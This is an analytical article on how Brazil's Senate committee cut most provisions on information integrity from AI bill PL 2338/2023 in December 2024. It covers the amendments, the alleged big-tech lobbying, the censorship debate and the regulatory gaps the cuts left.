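In the bill, information integrity means roughly that the public can get reliable, accurate and diverse information. In the first week of December 2024, Gomes took content-recommendation systems off the high-risk list and then deleted two of the three provisions that gave the concept practical effect. The concept stayed in the bill as a general foundation and a definition. InternetLab is not known to have made a statement on the removal.

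### Where the concept appeared

The substitute text that Gomes presented in *Complementação de Voto* on 3 December contains most of the disputed wording. Article 2 lists information integrity among the law's foundations and links it to the "reliability, accuracy and consistency" of information. Article 4 defines it as the result of an information ecosystem that provides reliable, diverse and accurate knowledge in time to promote freedom of expression. Neither provision creates a duty, and their wording doesn't quite match, since Article 2 refers to consistency and Article 4 to diversity.

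Three other articles gave information integrity a larger role. Article 15 set the criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list, one of which was a risk to freedom of expression, information integrity, political pluralism or the democratic process. The SIA, a network of regulators coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD), would decide what to add. Article 31 covered developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code. Before a commercial launch, they had to look for foreseeable risks to information integrity, free expression, fundamental rights and the environment, and take steps to reduce them. Regulators could demand proof of this in a formal proceeding. Article 42 required companies to report serious incidents, including serious violations of information integrity.

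Article 14 of the 28 November text also listed certain internet systems as high risk. Data Privacy Brasil described this item as a rule on algorithms that hold people's time and attention. The Brazilian news outlet Núcleo, in *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), said it covered the curation, recommendation and automated distribution of content, which would include the feeds of YouTube, TikTok and X.

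The high-risk classification of recommendation systems was part of the same dispute because these systems largely decide what people see. An accurate article does little for public debate if no feed shows it. The classification would have required an algorithmic impact assessment and measures against discriminatory bias, and given users the rights to an explanation and human review.

### From 28 November to 10 December

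| Provision | 28 November | 3 December | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation and definition (articles 2 and 4) | Included | Kept | Kept |
| Recommendation systems as high risk (article 14) | Included | Deleted | Still out |
| Criterion for new high-risk uses (article 15) | Included | Kept | Deleted |
| Duty on generative AI developers (article 31) | Included | Kept | Deleted |
| Reporting of serious incidents (article 42) | Included | Kept | Kept |
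| Separate law for rules on online content (article 77) | Absent | Rejected | Added |

Gomes read out a summary of his new text at a committee meeting on 28 November. According to the meeting's record, Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he called information integrity inseparable from freedom of expression exercised responsibly. He had dropped large-scale use as a criterion for high risk at Senator Izalci Lucas's request. The committee's chair, Carlos Viana, gave senators until 2 December to propose further amendments.

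Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, used the extra time to file amendments. In amendment 153, he asked Gomes to take internet applications off the high-risk list and delete both the article 15 criterion and article 31. Amendment 154 targeted the mention of information integrity in article 42. Amendment 157 added a rule that only specific legislation could regulate the circulation of online content where free expression was at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it. Izalci Lucas and Mecias de Jesus also wanted internet applications off the list.

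Senator Rogério Carvalho, of the governing Workers' Party, instead proposed treating the large-scale distribution or amplification of content as high risk on services likely to attract children. Gomes rejected this, partly because the bill already banned AI for producing child sexual abuse material. That was a weak reason, since the ban does not govern what a video app recommends to a child. The ban is also narrow. Núcleo's *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024) pointed out that it covers only systems designed to produce such material.

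On 3 December Gomes partly met the opposition's demands by deleting the item on internet applications, which he called too generic and a possible threat to important sectors. But he kept the criterion in article 15, arguing that the United Nations, Unesco and the G20 had already developed the concept of information integrity. He added that algorithms should not improperly filter the information that reaches the public. Under this version, regulators could still have put recommendation systems back on the high-risk list.

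Two days later he conceded most of the remaining points. Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records that he deleted the criterion and article 31 and accepted amendment 157 as article 77. His reason was the need to guarantee freedom of expression. He kept the wording in article 42 because it concerned only the reporting of serious incidents. He also kept article 47, which Rogério had wanted to delete. That article makes the ANPD the regulator for economic activities that have no regulator of their own.

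Brasil de Fato attributed the changes to a deal between the government and the opposition before the committee's vote. The government kept the foundation and the definition. Randolfe Rodrigues, its leader in Congress, said the deal had removed a "somewhat confusing" provision without harming the principle. Rogério also chose not to press his amendment against the copyright rules in committee, but there is no evidence that this was part of the deal. Just before the vote, Viana declared that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity, although the text had just lost two of its provisions on the subject.

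Randolfe had told the committee that he wanted to debate amendments 153 and 157 again on the floor, but the main deletions stood. Martins (2025), in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, reports that the version the Senate passed on 10 December left recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list and dropped most references to information integrity. The bill still defined the term, according to Núcleo. It is unclear whether senators voted separately on either amendment.

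### Company lobbying

Technology companies had openly fought an earlier bill to regulate online platforms, PL 2630/2020, known as the "Fake News Bill". Google said in a banner on its Brazilian home page that the bill would confuse people about what was true, and Meta bought a full-page newspaper advertisement against it. Congress shelved the bill in 2024. Martins writes that the campaign hurt the companies' reputations, so they left the case against the AI bill to sympathetic senators and to experts from organisations they funded. Google did, however, appear at a committee hearing.

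It is harder to show that companies were behind the December amendments. People working in or around the Senate told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. Anonymous sources also described Rogério to the outlet as a spokesperson for big tech on the committee. Núcleo asked for the list of outside visitors to the committee's last meetings, but the Senate refused, citing data protection law.

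Martins reports that a group of senators went to Washington in March 2024 and met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. Two of the senators later filed dozens of amendments, some with identical wording. But when Senator Chico Rodrigues told the committee about what appears to be the same trip, he named five participants, including himself but not Rogério. The trip is therefore weak evidence of where Rogério's amendments came from.

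The industry confederation CNI had the related aim of a closed list of high-risk uses, which would have let regulators act only on risks named in the law. Gomes refused, and the list stayed open. Regulators can therefore add uses to it, and the criteria in article 15 mattered so much because they determine which ones.

The government's position was mixed. In late November, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, communication researchers writing in Brasil de Fato, accused it of helping to weaken the bill after its economic ministries joined the talks. But Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil told Núcleo that talks with companies had dragged on because the government insisted on keeping information integrity somewhere in the text.

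### Would the deleted wording have allowed censorship?

Rogério's main objection was about who would have the power to say which information was reliable, accurate or consistent. He put that question to the committee and warned of a "ministry of truth". To support his point, he read out a passage that he said had been removed. But Gomes had kept that passage, which is in article 2, and deleted different wording.

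Article 31 would have required a chatbot's developer to look for errors before launch, such as giving voters the wrong election date, and reduce them, perhaps by sending users to the electoral court's website. It gave nobody the power to remove a post or rule on whether a statement was true. Senator Humberto Costa defended the provision by telling the committee that the bill dealt with those who produce information using AI, not those who spread it, and that anyone who asks an AI system for an article should get reliable information. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders told Núcleo that information integrity was about making systems more reliable and should not be seen as a way to force platforms to moderate individual posts.

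The vagueness was a problem, though. Even Zanatta, who supported the bill, said that specialists did not agree on what information integrity meant, which is hard to reconcile with Gomes's claim that international bodies had already worked the concept out. A developer unsure of what regulators would accept might make its chatbot refuse all political questions, and people would then find out less even though no official had censored anything. Costa weakened his case by saying that users should be guaranteed "true" information, since Article 31 only called for developers to reduce risks.

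Rogério's written argument in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* (2024) was more careful. He relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires limits on expression to have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. He concluded that Congress, not regulators, should make the rules on moderation and recommendation. This is a fair point against the article 15 criterion, which let regulators extend the high-risk list themselves after allowing public participation and studying the likely impact. It is weaker against article 31, because Congress itself would have enacted that duty.

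The deletions also removed some protection for free expression. The article 15 criterion covered threats to freedom of expression as well as to information integrity, so regulators could have used it against a system that suppressed lawful speech on a large scale. Reporters Without Borders described the deleted high-risk item as covering moderation too. If so, users could have demanded an explanation and a human review when an automated filter took down their posts.

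### What the law would miss

Supporters feared that without these provisions the law would overlook harm to public debate. The bill still addresses some of that harm where generative AI is involved. Developers of general-purpose and generative systems that pose a systemic risk must document how they test for foreseeable risks. Systems that generate synthetic content must attach an identifier to it, which helps with deepfakes, the problem Randolfe had stressed most.

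However, a fraudster can use a tool that adds no label, or try to remove the label. Senator Zenaide Maia told the committee that someone had faked her face and voice to ask mayors for something, and that some of them had believed it. Article 31 might have led developers to make such impersonations harder to create.

The gap is wider for recommendation systems. Neither labels nor tests of generative models would stop a feed from promoting false content that people wrote themselves. Regulators can still add systems that endanger children's development or people's mental health to the high-risk list, and a feed might meet either criterion. But a platform would probably argue that article 77 leaves the matter to a separate law.

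The scope of article 77 is debatable. Reporters Without Borders read the changes as removing moderation and recommendation systems from the law entirely. On a narrower reading, closer to Rogério's written reasons, the article only stops regulators from making new rules on online content. The bill's general protections, such as the right not to suffer unlawful discrimination, would then still apply to platforms.

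### Reactions to the deal

On 3 December Data Privacy Brasil named the rule on recommendation systems among the provisions that industry was trying to remove. Two days later that rule was gone, along with the criterion and article 31. Zanatta and Rielli nonetheless viewed the committee's consensus "very positively" and urged the Senate to pass the bill. They discussed the changes as possible setbacks, but thought it crucial that regulators could still identify new high-risk uses.

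André Fernandes, a director of IP.rec, a law and technology research institute in Recife, called the deletions a problem. He blamed pressure from the rapporteur's political base, which he described as supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. But he told Agência Brasil, in a report that Brasil de Fato republished, that the cuts might make no difference because information integrity was still one of the law's foundations. IP.rec belongs to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, but his comments are not a statement by the coalition.

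His hope seems optimistic. A judge can use a foundation to interpret a duty, but the bill had lost most of the duties that mentioned information integrity. The main one left is the duty to report serious incidents, which depends on regulators to set deadlines and decide what counts as serious. A company might therefore have to report a grave violation of information integrity that it had no explicit duty to prevent.

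InternetLab joined other organisations' strategy work on platform regulation in 2023, while PL 2630 was before Congress, and its workshops on climate disinformation show that it took disinformation seriously. But this work does not establish whether it wanted an AI law to address disinformation, or which side it would have taken on the removal.
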